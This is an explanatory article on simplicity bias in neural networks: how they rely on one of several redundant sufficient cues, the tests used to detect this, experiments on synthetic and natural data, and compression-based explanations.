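# Simplicity bias and redundant training signals: why neural networks often use one sufficient cue and ignore the rest

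## What it means for a training signal to be redundant, and for a network to ignore it

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to fit data with simple functions, even when more complicated functions would fit equally well. It matters most when the training data contain several cues that are each enough to predict the right answer. A network can then reach a perfect training score by depending on one of them, and the score does not show which cue it uses or whether it also learned the others.

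Suppose that every input has two cues, A and B. A cue (many papers say "feature") is any property of the input that carries information about the label, the answer the network should give. The cues and the label are each either +1 or −1, and in the training data all three always agree. The rule "follow A" therefore scores 100%, as do "follow B" and the fallback rule "follow A, or B when A is missing". These rules give different answers only on inputs that never occur in training.

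| Input | Follow A | Follow B | Fallback rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = +1, B = +1 (as in training) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A = −1, B = −1 (as in training) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A = +1, B = −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| A = −1, B = +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| A missing, B = +1 | guess | +1 | +1 |
| A missing, B = −1 | guess | −1 | −1 |
| A = +1, B missing | +1 | guess | +1 |
| A = −1, B missing | −1 | guess | −1 |

The rule "follow A" and the fallback rule "follow A, or B if A is missing" give the same answer whenever both cues are present, even when the cues conflict, so a test can only distinguish them by removing A.

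A and B are each a sufficient cue, meaning that a network could answer every training example correctly using that cue alone. A redundant signal is a cue, label or explanation that adds nothing to training accuracy once another sufficient cue is in use. A redundant signal can still be informative. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes two measures of a variable's importance. Marginal importance is the fall in prediction error when a model that could only guess a constant gains that variable. Conditional importance is the rise in error when a model with every variable loses that one. If the two labels are equally common, guessing gives 50% error and either cue gives none, so A and B each have a marginal importance of 50 percentage points. Each has a conditional importance of zero because the other cue remains, although removing both would return the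 error to 50%.

Data are underspecified when several rules fit them equally well but disagree on other inputs. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an article on unintended strategies in neural networks, gives an example in which stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of an image and moons in the other two corners, so a network can tell them apart by either shape or position. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to the whole training procedure, which is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on data like the training data. They distinguish this from cases where a cue adds information that the other cues lack. For example, surgeons' ink marks around a skin lesion may reflect a doctor's judgement based on information outside the photograph. If so, a predictor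 has to use the ink to reach the lowest possible error on such photographs. In the star and moon example, a network could ignore either cue without increasing its training error.

### How training settles on a rule

A neural network computes its answer through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps in between. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers the network multiplies by. A minimal network for the example needs only two weights. It computes the score w_A·A + w_B·B, counting a missing cue as zero, and answers with the sign of the score. Weights of (3, 0) give "follow A", (0, 3) give "follow B", and (2, 1) give the fallback rule. On every training example, all three produce a score of 3 in favour of the correct label.

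The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on the training set, the examples used to adjust the weights. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

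The steps shrink as the loss falls. Under the common logistic loss, each example's contribution to a step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the score in favour of the correct label. That factor is one half when m is zero and less than one twentieth when m is 3, regardless of which cue raised the score. If A has already raised it, the weight on B receives only small updates. Gradient starvation is when a network learns one cue more slowly because another has already reduced the training error.

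Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It is a common form of regularisation, which steers training towards some of the functions that fit the data over others. In the two-weight network the penalty is proportional to 9 for (3, 0), 5 for (2, 1) and 4.5 for an even split, so here weight decay favours spreading the weight over both cues. That result depends on A and B being equally easy to read. In a photograph, one cue may be a patch of colour and the other the outline of an animal, which may need many more weights to detect.

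After training, developers usually measure accuracy on a held-out test set, drawn at random from the same source as the training set. In the example, this test cannot tell the rules apart, because A and B agree there too. A shifted test set, whose examples differ from the training data in some known way, can. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe a well-known case in which the task is to sort pictures of birds into water birds and land birds, and the background usually matches the bird in training. A shifted test set might show water birds on land. The background is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in training but fails elsewhere. Because it doesn't always match the bird even in training, it is not strictly a sufficient cue, and many real datasets are like this.

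### Encoded and used

Saying that a network "ignores" B can mean either that it doesn't encode B or that it doesn't use B. A network encodes B if B can be read off its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its answer. It uses B if changing B, with all else fixed, changes its output. A network may encode B without using it.

Researchers usually test whether a network encodes a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the network's activations, while leaving the network's weights unchanged. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) uses a linear probe to determine what a network "represents". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, describes the limits of probes. An accurate probe shows that the information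 is present, but it may be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. An inaccurate probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to extract it. A very flexible probe can fit patterns that come from the probe rather than the network. Researchers usually check for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and measuring how much worse it does.

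Redundant cues also make probe results harder to interpret. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may succeed because the network encodes which word it is, and the word largely determines the category. If cues A and B always agree, a probe for B that is fitted and tested on the training data would succeed even on a network that encoded only A. The probe needs inputs on which A and B vary independently.

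Researchers can also delete information about a property from the activations and check whether the output changes. If behaviour gets worse, the deleted information probably contributed to it, provided that the deletion removed nothing else. Barez and colleagues warn that the information may still be in use even if behaviour stays the same, because a second copy or another route through the network can preserve the answer.

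### The randomisation test and the conflict test

Two tests of whether a network uses a cue change only the input and need no access to the activations. One is the randomisation test, which shuffles a single cue across examples, leaving everything else in place, so that the cue carries no information about the label. If accuracy does not fall, the network does not need that cue for its answers. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) applies the test both to a cue and to everything else in the input. When two labels are equally common, a network depends exclusively on cue A if shuffling A lowers accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, and shuffling everything except A leaves accuracy unchanged.

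They compare the network's raw scores as well as its accuracy, because accuracy alone can miss a signal's effect on the output. Under the fallback rule with weights of (2, 1), for example, shuffling B leaves every answer correct but lowers the score from 3 to 1 on half the examples.

The test can also understate dependence when cues overlap. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), a mathematics paper that uses the method, cautions that when one of two closely correlated variables is shuffled, a model may recover the lost information from the other. For example, if a network takes a majority vote among three agreeing cues, shuffling any one of them leaves accuracy at 100% because the other two outvote it, but shuffling two at once lowers accuracy to 75%.

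Another objection, raised in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), is that shuffling correlated variables creates examples far from anything in the training data, where a model's output reflects how it happens to extrapolate. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats the warning with the example of records that describe retired children. The problem is unavoidable when cues are perfectly redundant. Shuffling A in the two-cue example gives half the inputs an A that contradicts B, which never happened in training. On those inputs, the test measures which cue determines the network's output when the two disagree.

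The conflict test asks that question directly. It presents inputs on which two cues that always agreed in training point to different answers, and records which one the network's answer follows. The best-known version comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which combined the shape of one category of object with the surface texture of another. (CNNs, convolutional neural networks, are a standard type of image classifier.)

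It is easy to read too much into tests that pair the shape of one category with the texture of another. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, distinguish preference, which cue dominates when the two disagree, from reliance, how much success on ordinary inputs depends on each cue. The network may still encode the losing cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the usual practice of reporting the outcome as a ratio of shape answers to texture answers. A network that picks the shape category 8% of the time and the texture category 2% of the time gets the same ratio as one that picks them 80% and 20% of the time, though the first network responds far less to either cue. They also require both cues to be recognisable and equally strong, since a faint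 shape under a vivid texture would lose for reasons that have little to do with the network. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that a cue may win because it is conspicuous, and that in the commonly used test images the texture covers the background as well as the object.

Burgert and colleagues prefer to weaken one cue at a time and measure the loss of accuracy, which corresponds to the "missing" rows of the table above. This avoids forcing the network to choose between cues, but the losses are hard to compare because blurring an image and distorting its outlines have no common unit. Jiang and colleagues argue that a larger loss may mean only that one operation destroyed more of the useful information.

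Applied to the two-cue example, with equally common labels, the tests come out as follows.

| Test | Follow A | Follow B | Fallback rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with A shuffled | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy with B shuffled | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Cue followed in a conflict | A | B | A |
| Accuracy with A removed | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with B removed | 100% | 50% | 100% |

A researcher who ran only the randomisation and conflict tests would wrongly conclude that B never affects the fallback rule's answers, because B affects them on every input that lacks A.

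### The forms that extra supervision takes

Developers often add information to training in the hope that the network will learn a better rule. They might add an extra input, such as B supplied alongside A, but the loss doesn't require the network to use it. They might instead add an extra target, such as a second label that the network must predict. The loss then penalizes errors on that label, so the network has to learn to predict it, but the computation behind the original answer may still not use it. Hermann and Lampinen study a case of this kind, in which a network must report both an easy cue and a hard one.

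A written explanation of why an answer is correct can be an extra input, which the network reads before answering, or an extra target, which the network has to produce. These two uses affect training differently.

Whether more examples help depends on their content. All three rules still score perfectly after a thousand more examples on which A and B agree. But if even one example is added on which A and B conflict, and it is labelled according to B, "follow A" and the fallback rule no longer have perfect scores.

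### What "simple" can mean

Explanations of why networks settle on one cue usually appeal to simplicity, which has several meanings. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels. A cue whose positive and negative values lie on either side of a point needs one piece, and a cue whose values alternate in bands needs more. Hermann and Lampinen measure a cue's difficulty by the size of the smallest network that can extract it. Marty and colleagues use description length, the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its errors on the data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that description length depends on the language chosen for the description, and that the number of weights and their overall size are common substitutes. Others call a function simple if networks learn it early in training;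 Barez and colleagues describe a tendency to learn coarse statistics of the data, such as how often single words occur, before finer ones. Simple can also mean low frequency, where a function's output changes slowly as its input changes.

These measures can rank rules differently. A pattern of a thousand equal bands with alternating labels has a short description, but its boundary has 999 pieces and its frequency is high. A single straight boundary at an arbitrary position, specified to fifty decimal places, has one piece but a long description. The claim that networks prefer simple rules therefore means little unless the measure of simplicity is specified.

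Researchers disagree about whether regularisation such as weight decay pushes a network towards one cue or several, and about when an extra input, target or explanation improves performance on new inputs. They also disagree about how much one can infer about a network's internal reasoning from its answers, since different rules can produce identical answers throughout training.

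## Experiments in which networks use one of several sufficient cues

Most of the evidence that networks use one sufficient cue and neglect the others comes from artificial data, where experimenters can guarantee that each cue is sufficient and shuffle one cue without changing the others. This is rarely possible with photographs.

### A linear coordinate among slabs

In 2020, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which each input has 50 numerical coordinates and one of two labels. Each coordinate is a sufficient cue for the label. The first, called the linear coordinate, is between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold at zero separates them. On each of the other 49, called slab coordinates, positive and negative examples occupy alternating bands. With five bands, a classifier that reads only one slab coordinate needs a boundary with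 four straight pieces. The team randomly rotated the data before training, so each number the network received was a mixture of all 50 coordinates.

The researchers trained networks on 50,000 examples and then applied the randomisation test twice. They first shuffled only the linear coordinate, then shuffled all 49 slab coordinates at once so that the networks could not use an intact slab in place of a shuffled one.

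The test score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the network's raw outputs rank positive examples above negative ones. A score of 1.0 means that every positive example ranks above every negative one. Random ranking would score 0.5 when the two labels are equally common.

| Training data | Simplest cue | Score with simplest cue shuffled | Score with all other cues shuffled |
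|---|---|---|---|
| 1 linear coordinate, 49 five-slab coordinates | Linear coordinate | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 1 five-slab coordinate, 49 seven-slab coordinates | Five-slab coordinate | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit joined to a photograph | Digit | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.5 in the third column means the network's outputs carry no information about the label once the simplest cue is shuffled, even though all the other cues still indicate the right answer. A score of 1.0 in the last column means the network ranks the examples perfectly when only the simplest cue is intact. The raw outputs also barely changed when the other cues were random, which rules out a fallback rule like the one with weights (2, 1).

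The second row shows that a cue's relative simplicity determines whether networks use it. Networks ignored five-slab coordinates when a linear one was also available, but relied entirely on a five-slab coordinate when the alternatives had seven slabs.

The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate and kept the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy using slabs alone. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on one linear coordinate and 249 slabs. Changing the optimiser (the formula for each training step), the type of non-linear step or the strength of weight decay made no difference.

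They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and noise in all the others. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the slab coordinate have barely moved from their random starting values, and the weights on the linear coordinate are larger by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates.

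The proof is seriously limited by the number of coordinates it assumes. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, pointed out that the proof in the draft by Shah and colleagues needed more than e^6400 coordinates. That figure is for a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 1, which the meta-reviewer called unrealistically large. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

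The meta-reviewer also asked whether the effect depended on having many complex cues, and whether larger initial weights would remove it. In their published experiments, Shah and colleagues still found the effect with just two coordinates, one linear and one with seven slabs, where the scores were 0.51 and 1.00. Multiplying the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 did not change the result.

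### Digits joined to photographs

The last row of the table comes from images that join pictures from two standard collections, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Images in one class joined a zero to a photograph of a car, and images in the other joined a one to a photograph of a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image classifiers of the time on 50,000 of these images. All four depended on the digit and gave the same answers when the photographs were shuffled. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result.

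The two cues were slightly unequal because the photograph alone was not quite sufficient. GoogLeNet, one of the four classifiers, reached 95.4% accuracy at telling the cars from the trucks without any digits.

A different kind of test also suggested that another of the classifiers, DenseNet121, relied on the digit. The team computed a single small change that worsens the network's answers when added to every image, and the digit's pixels accounted for 99.3% of that change. Neither test shows whether the classifiers also encode the photograph, and researchers re-examined the dataset in 2026 to find out.

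### A simple cue that is less accurate than the others

Shah and colleagues also tested a case in which, unlike in the experiments above, the neglected cues could improve the network's accuracy. They made the linear coordinate uninformative on 10% of examples by giving it a random value between −0.1 and 0.1. Guessing on those examples is right half the time, so the best possible accuracy from this coordinate alone is 95%. Each of the 49 other coordinates had seven slabs and still allowed 100% accuracy.

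The team trained fully connected networks of six sizes and searched 180 combinations of training settings for each size, keeping the combination that did best on validation data. The networks still reached only 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on test data. Shuffling all 49 slab coordinates barely changed accuracy, while shuffling the linear coordinate lowered it to 50%. Networks of the same sizes trained without the linear coordinate reached roughly 100%.

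Training scores ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, well above the 95% that the linear coordinate allows. The networks had therefore fit most of the examples on which the linear coordinate failed, but in a way that did not carry over to new examples. The training error left by the linear coordinate was not enough to make them use the slabs.

How far simplicity bias matters outside designed datasets was disputed from the start. The meta-reviewer of the paper by Shah and colleagues argued that, for any bias, one can construct a task where it does harm, so harm on a specially built dataset does not show harm on natural images. They also questioned what would count as a "feature" in a natural image, since it could be a pixel, a patch or the output of a filter.

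### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues tested deep neural networks (DNNs) on properties that people would recognise. They added colour to images from dSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background. During training, colour, scale, shape and orientation always changed together, so any one of them was enough to identify the class. For example, one class might contain only small white squares at a certain angle, and another only large red ellipses at a different angle.

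Three classes and four properties give 81 possible combinations. The training set contains three of them, and the conflict test uses all 81. Each property's score is the percentage of combinations for which the network's answer matches the class that the property indicates. A network that follows colour alone scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other property, since each of the others agrees with colour on a third of the combinations.

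The team trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They repeated the training ten times for each, from different initial weights. Colour scored close to 100% in all three. The other properties stayed at 33.3% in the feedforward network and the vision transformer, but ResNet20 also responded somewhat to scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour varied at random in training, and so was no longer useful, the networks mainly used scale.

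Scimeca and colleagues then measured how hard each property is to learn by itself. They trained versions of ResNet20 with different widths and recorded how many weights the network needed to reach a training error below 1%.

| Property | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The ranking matches ResNet20's order of preference. None of the networks tested fully learned orientation, so although it was a sufficient cue in principle, it may not have been one for these networks.

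The pattern was weaker in photographs of faces. The team used a dataset of about 33,000 faces and made ethnicity, gender and age equally valid cues for a two-way classification. All three types of network followed ethnicity most, then gender, then age, but no property dominated as colour had. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used some unlabelled property. Combining the three cues could produce a similar result, since a network that took a majority vote among them would match each one on 75% of the test combinations.

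### Two group operations that agree on the training data

In the experiments above, each cue is a separate property of the input. Two rules can also use the same input and give the same answer on every training example. One team studied this case with group operations, where researchers can check exactly which rule a network has learned.

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, subject to a few conditions. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The group S5 consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. The 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps form a smaller group, A5. The group Z2 has two elements, 0 and 1, which combine by addition, except that 1 plus 1 gives 0.

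An element of A5×Z2 is an even rearrangement paired with a switch setting, so this group also has 120 elements. The operation combines the rearrangements and the switch settings separately. Elements of S5 can also be written as such pairs, because every odd rearrangement is an even one combined with a fixed swap, say of the first two objects. The switch setting then shows whether that swap is present.

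The two operations can differ only when the first element's switch is on, because S5 then exchanges the roles of the two fixed objects in the second rearrangement before combining, and A5×Z2 does not. They therefore agree on all 7,200 pairs in which the first switch is off. They also agree on 720 of the other pairs, because the exchange leaves six of the 60 even rearrangements unchanged. In total they agree on 7,920 of the 14,400 pairs, or 55%.

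The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take two elements and output their product, using only the 7,920 pairs on which the operations agree. The other 6,480 pairs, on which the operations disagree, serve as a conflict test. Of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, about 4% learned the whole table for S5, about 6% learned the table for A5×Z2, and about 90% learned neither. With so few successes, the difference between 4% and 6% is only weak evidence that the networks favor A5×Z2.

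The networks in the largest category had found a pattern. In separate runs, the researchers trained networks on a random 60% of the pairs on which the two operations agree, and every network answered the remaining 40% correctly. Networks can evidently learn a general rule for the pairs on which the two groups agree and still extend it to other pairs in a way that fits neither group.

The team ran a much larger experiment with S4, the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and A4×Z2. Of 10,000 networks, 6.5% learned S4, 0.5% learned A4×Z2 and 93% learned neither, so 13 times as many learned S4 as A4×Z2. Those that learned S4 tended to finish with a lower training loss and smaller weights, but so did many that learned neither.

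It isn't clear what makes one group easier to learn than another. In a different pair of groups, networks only ever learned the one in which the order of the two elements doesn't matter, which seems simpler. The researchers could not find a measure of a group's complexity that always predicted which group the networks would learn.

### Two rules for forming English questions

English questions are a more familiar example. To turn "My dog can swim" into a question, a speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who sees only sentences like this could infer a word-order rule, which is to move the first auxiliary verb. English speakers actually follow a structural rule, which is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The structural rule turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the word-order rule turns it into "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

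In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial English in which every question fitted both rules. The training data also included other sentences that gave indirect hints. Those with a clause inside the subject, like the one about the dog, tend to favour the structural rule, while those with the extra clause at the end tend to favour the word-order rule. The team varied the proportions of the two kinds and trained 80 networks in each setting, each from a different random seed, which fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. On test questions where the rules disagree, a network that follows the structural rule scores 100% and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%.

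When structure-favouring sentences made up 10% of the mixture, average accuracy rose from nearly 0% to about 80%, but most seeds scored either near 0% or between 80% and 100%. Scores clustered in the same two ranges when these sentences made up 90% of the mixture. Even when all of the hinting sentences favoured the structural rule, some networks learned the word-order rule.

Network size affected whether networks trained from different seeds split between the two rules. With 90% structure-favouring sentences, networks with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy, so most applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Networks from different seeds differed more sharply at the larger size because each one was more consistent.

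Accuracy could exaggerate such a split because it counts each answer as either right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring the loss, which changes continuously, and also found two peaks.

In a related experiment, networks judged whether strings of brackets were well formed. They could check either that there were as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets nested properly. The string ")(" passes the first test but fails the second. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a large set of networks trained on strings for which both rules gave the right answer. All of them were perfect on data like their training data, but on other strings they fell into clusters that followed different systematic rules.

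### Natural images

Evidence from natural images is harder to interpret, because nobody knows all the cues they contain. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied images in which fine surface patterns matter more than outlines, including microscope images of tissue, fabrics and types of ground. They used a mathematical transformation that expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. The low-frequency patterns are gradual changes across the whole image, such as shading, and the high-frequency patterns are fine detail. (Frequency here describes the image, not the function that the network computes.)

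The team deleted some of the lowest frequencies from both training and test images and trained a network from scratch, then repeated this with different numbers of frequencies deleted. Accuracy on ordinary test data rose by up to 10%. Deleting part of an image cannot add information about its label, so the networks trained on complete images must have made poor use of the information in the higher frequencies.

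The improvement may have occurred because networks neglect fine detail when shading offers an easier cue, or because shading is a distraction that makes it harder to learn from a limited number of examples. Şirin and colleagues deleted frequencies from the test images one at a time to see which ones the networks used. For networks trained on complete images, most of the accuracy depended on a few of the lowest frequencies. This supports the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second.

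The effect was large when the test images differed from the training images. Simulated fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, lowered the accuracy of networks trained on complete images by as much as 70%. Deleting the low frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. The team also trained networks on ordinary photographs of objects in four kinds of setting, such as grass and rock, and tested the networks on photographs from a fifth. Deleting low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one of these tests and 4% in another.

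These results answer the objection that simplicity bias had been shown to do harm only on designed data, but the harm varies widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, where object outlines are informative, deleting low frequencies raised accuracy by only 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3% between runs. The neglected detail was more informative than the shading, so the study is closer to the experiment with the noisy linear coordinate than to one with equally informative cues.

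The reliability of an easy cue also affects whether networks use it. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs that also carried an artificial texture. The classifiers used the outputs of seven pretrained networks with fixed weights. The table shows their answers on images where the texture and the object indicated different classes.

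| Reliability of the texture in training | Answer matched the object | Answer matched the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 5% |
| 75% | 45% | 29% |
| 100% | 11% | 86% |

Most of the shift happened between 75% and 100%. However, the classifiers were not very accurate at recognizing the object. When the texture was reliable only 10% of the time, they reached just 58% accuracy on ordinary test images, so they could score far higher by using a perfectly reliable texture than by using the object.

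### What is stable and what varies with the random seed

Across these experiments, the cue that networks use is most predictable when one cue is much easier to learn than the others. Repeated runs and different types of network then nearly always depend on the same cue, as with the linear coordinate and colour.

When cues are equally easy to learn, the one a network uses depends on chance. Shah and colleagues trained several networks on data with 50 five-slab coordinates and no linear one, and different networks came to depend on different coordinates. The training set was small, so each network was only about 75% accurate. Averaging the outputs of ten networks raised accuracy by about 20%, because the networks made different mistakes. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven-slab data with a linear coordinate that was uninformative on half the examples. Every network depended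 on the linear coordinate and made the same mistakes, so averaging ten of them did not improve accuracy.

The group and question experiments fall between these extremes. Networks learned S4 far more often than A4×Z2, but not always, and changing the mixture of sentences changed the proportion of seeds that learned each grammatical rule. These results are consistent with the seed having more influence when two rules are closer in difficulty, but they don't establish it, because there is no common scale for comparing the difficulty of a colour with that of a grammatical rule.

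The type of network also affects how much the seed matters. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* compares transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, on data that fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical rule. (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) The LSTMs consistently learned the hierarchical rule, but the rule the transformers learned varied with the seed and the training settings.

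A network that has learned to use a harder cue can still start using a simpler one if training continues. Shah and colleagues took networks that already classified perfectly using seven-slab coordinates, replaced an unused coordinate with a linear one and continued training. The networks began to use the linear coordinate as well. When the starting weights were an even mixture of trained and random weights, the networks ended up using only the linear coordinate.

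Scimeca and colleagues also took networks that they had trained to follow a particular property, added random changes to the weights, and retrained the networks on images in which every property indicated the same label. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large changes. Those that had followed shape, scale or orientation shifted towards colour as the changes grew. Networks kept following shape after larger changes than they kept following scale, even though ResNet20 had used scale more than shape when trained from scratch. The order of the middle two properties, shape and scale, therefore depends on how one measures preference.

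Networks can also abandon a rule that already gives a perfect training score. In the study of group operations, researchers first trained networks on a random sample of the full S5 table until they had learned the table, then continued training on only the pairs for which S5 and A5×Z2 agree. About 7% of the networks partly lost the S5 table while still answering every training pair correctly, and a few later recovered it. When the groups were reversed, the figure was 8%.

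To find out when a network's outcome becomes fixed, the same team made small random changes to its weights at different points in training and then let training continue. The outcome became fixed some time after training began, but well before it showed in the network's answers on the conflicting pairs.

The number of runs limits what any of these studies can show about stability. Scimeca and colleagues ran each network ten times. If ten runs all give the same result, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. An outcome as rare as learning A4×Z2, which happened in 0.5% of 10,000 networks, would appear at least once in only about 5% of ten-run experiments and about a third of 80-run experiments.

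## First explanation: networks settle on the shortest sufficient rule

One explanation for why networks ignore some sufficient cues is that training works like data compression. The network learns the rule that gives the shortest total description of the training labels. A second sufficient cue would lengthen the description without correcting any errors, so the network leaves it out.

### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

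Imagine a sender who has to transmit the training labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. Marty and colleagues write the expected length of this message, apart from a part that is the same for every rule, as

total cost = L + N × e

L is the number of bits needed to state the rule and N is the number of training examples. e is the average number of extra bits per label that the sender needs because the rule's predicted probabilities differ from the true ones. Marty and colleagues hypothesize that a trained network behaves like the rule that requires the fewest bits in total.

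Suppose rule A takes 20 bits to describe and rule B takes 60. If both are perfect, e is zero for each, and A is 40 bits shorter at every dataset size. A rule that used both cues might take 80 bits and would correct no errors. The theory therefore predicts that a network will ignore B completely, and that more data of the same kind will not change this.

Now suppose that A is wrong on 5% of examples. A then does best by giving its answer a probability of 95%. Encoding a label with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so each label takes 0.074 bits when A is right and 4.32 bits when A is wrong, an average of about 0.286. B doesn't need these bits, which makes up for its extra 40 bits after about 140 examples.

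| Training examples | Total for A if perfect | Total for A if wrong on 5% | Total for B, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 bits | 34.3 bits | 60 bits |
| 100 | 20 bits | 48.6 bits | 60 bits |
| 140 | 20 bits | 60.1 bits | 60 bits |
| 1,000 | 20 bits | 306.4 bits | 60 bits |

The crossover equals the difference in the rules' description lengths divided by the difference in the excess bits per example they need to encode the data. It comes later if the better rule is more complicated and sooner if the simple rule makes more mistakes.

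### Predicting when networks switch cues

Nobody can compute the shortest description of a rule in general, so Marty and colleagues estimate L from a learning curve, using prequential coding. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. Before each block, the sender trains a network on the labels already sent and uses its predictions to encode the next ones. The receiver can train an identical network, so the sender never has to transmit the rule. Early labels take more bits because the network has not yet learned the rule. The sum of these extra bits is the estimate of L, so a rule counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. For example, if a network guessed between two equally common labels for 20 examples and then made no mistakes, the estimate would be 20 bits.

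The team tested how much worse networks predict labels when they use only one cue. They trained networks on data in which they had shuffled everything except that cue, then measured how well those networks predicted labels on ordinary data.

The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit, coloured red or green, was below 5. In some images green meant a low digit and red a high one, and in the others the colours were reversed. Some versions of the task also had a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels down the right-hand edge, that indicated the colour code. A network that had memorised the watermarks could work out the label from the colour without reading the digit.

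In one test, there were no watermarks, the digit always gave the right label, and colour gave it 75% of the time. The theory predicts that networks will use colour when the training set is small and the digit when it is large. In another test, the digit gave the right label only 85% of the time, the two colour codes were equally common, and there were 100 watermarks to memorise. The theory predicts that networks will use the digit until there is enough data to make memorising the watermarks worthwhile.

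Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on training sets of many sizes and used the randomisation test to find which cue mattered most at each size. In both tests, the networks switched cues at about the predicted point. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points were usually close, with a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to the digit earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from it later when watermarks were added.

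The networks switched gradually, but the theory predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their list of candidate rules, which has no rule that combines a simple cue with part of a complex one.

The watermark test also shows how more data can make a network less robust. Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate training set sizes, then fell as the networks learned the watermarks. If new images had unfamiliar watermarks, a network trained on less data could do better.

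The predictions match the observations impressively well, but the estimates of L come from training the same kind of network on each cue separately. The experiment therefore shows that separate learning curves can predict which cue a network will use when cues are available together. It is weaker evidence that networks minimise description length, because a network may use a cue that takes few examples to learn just because it learns that cue first. Comparing switching points also cannot test the case of two perfect cues, where the theory predicts no switch.

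### A preference that exists before training

Networks may settle on short rules because of how their weights relate to the functions they compute. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, credits Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) with the proposal that this relationship is biased towards simple functions, so that randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple ones.

Rules that are more common among random weights can be given shorter descriptions. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) construct a code in which the length of a rule is the logarithm of the ratio between the total volume of possible weights and the volume that computes approximately that rule. In this code, a 20-bit rule occupies about one part in a million of the weight space, and a 60-bit rule about one part in a billion billion. Random weights are therefore about a trillion times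 more likely to compute the 20-bit rule. Gradient descent starts from random weights and may be more likely to end up in a large region than a tiny one, although it does not pick its final weights at random.

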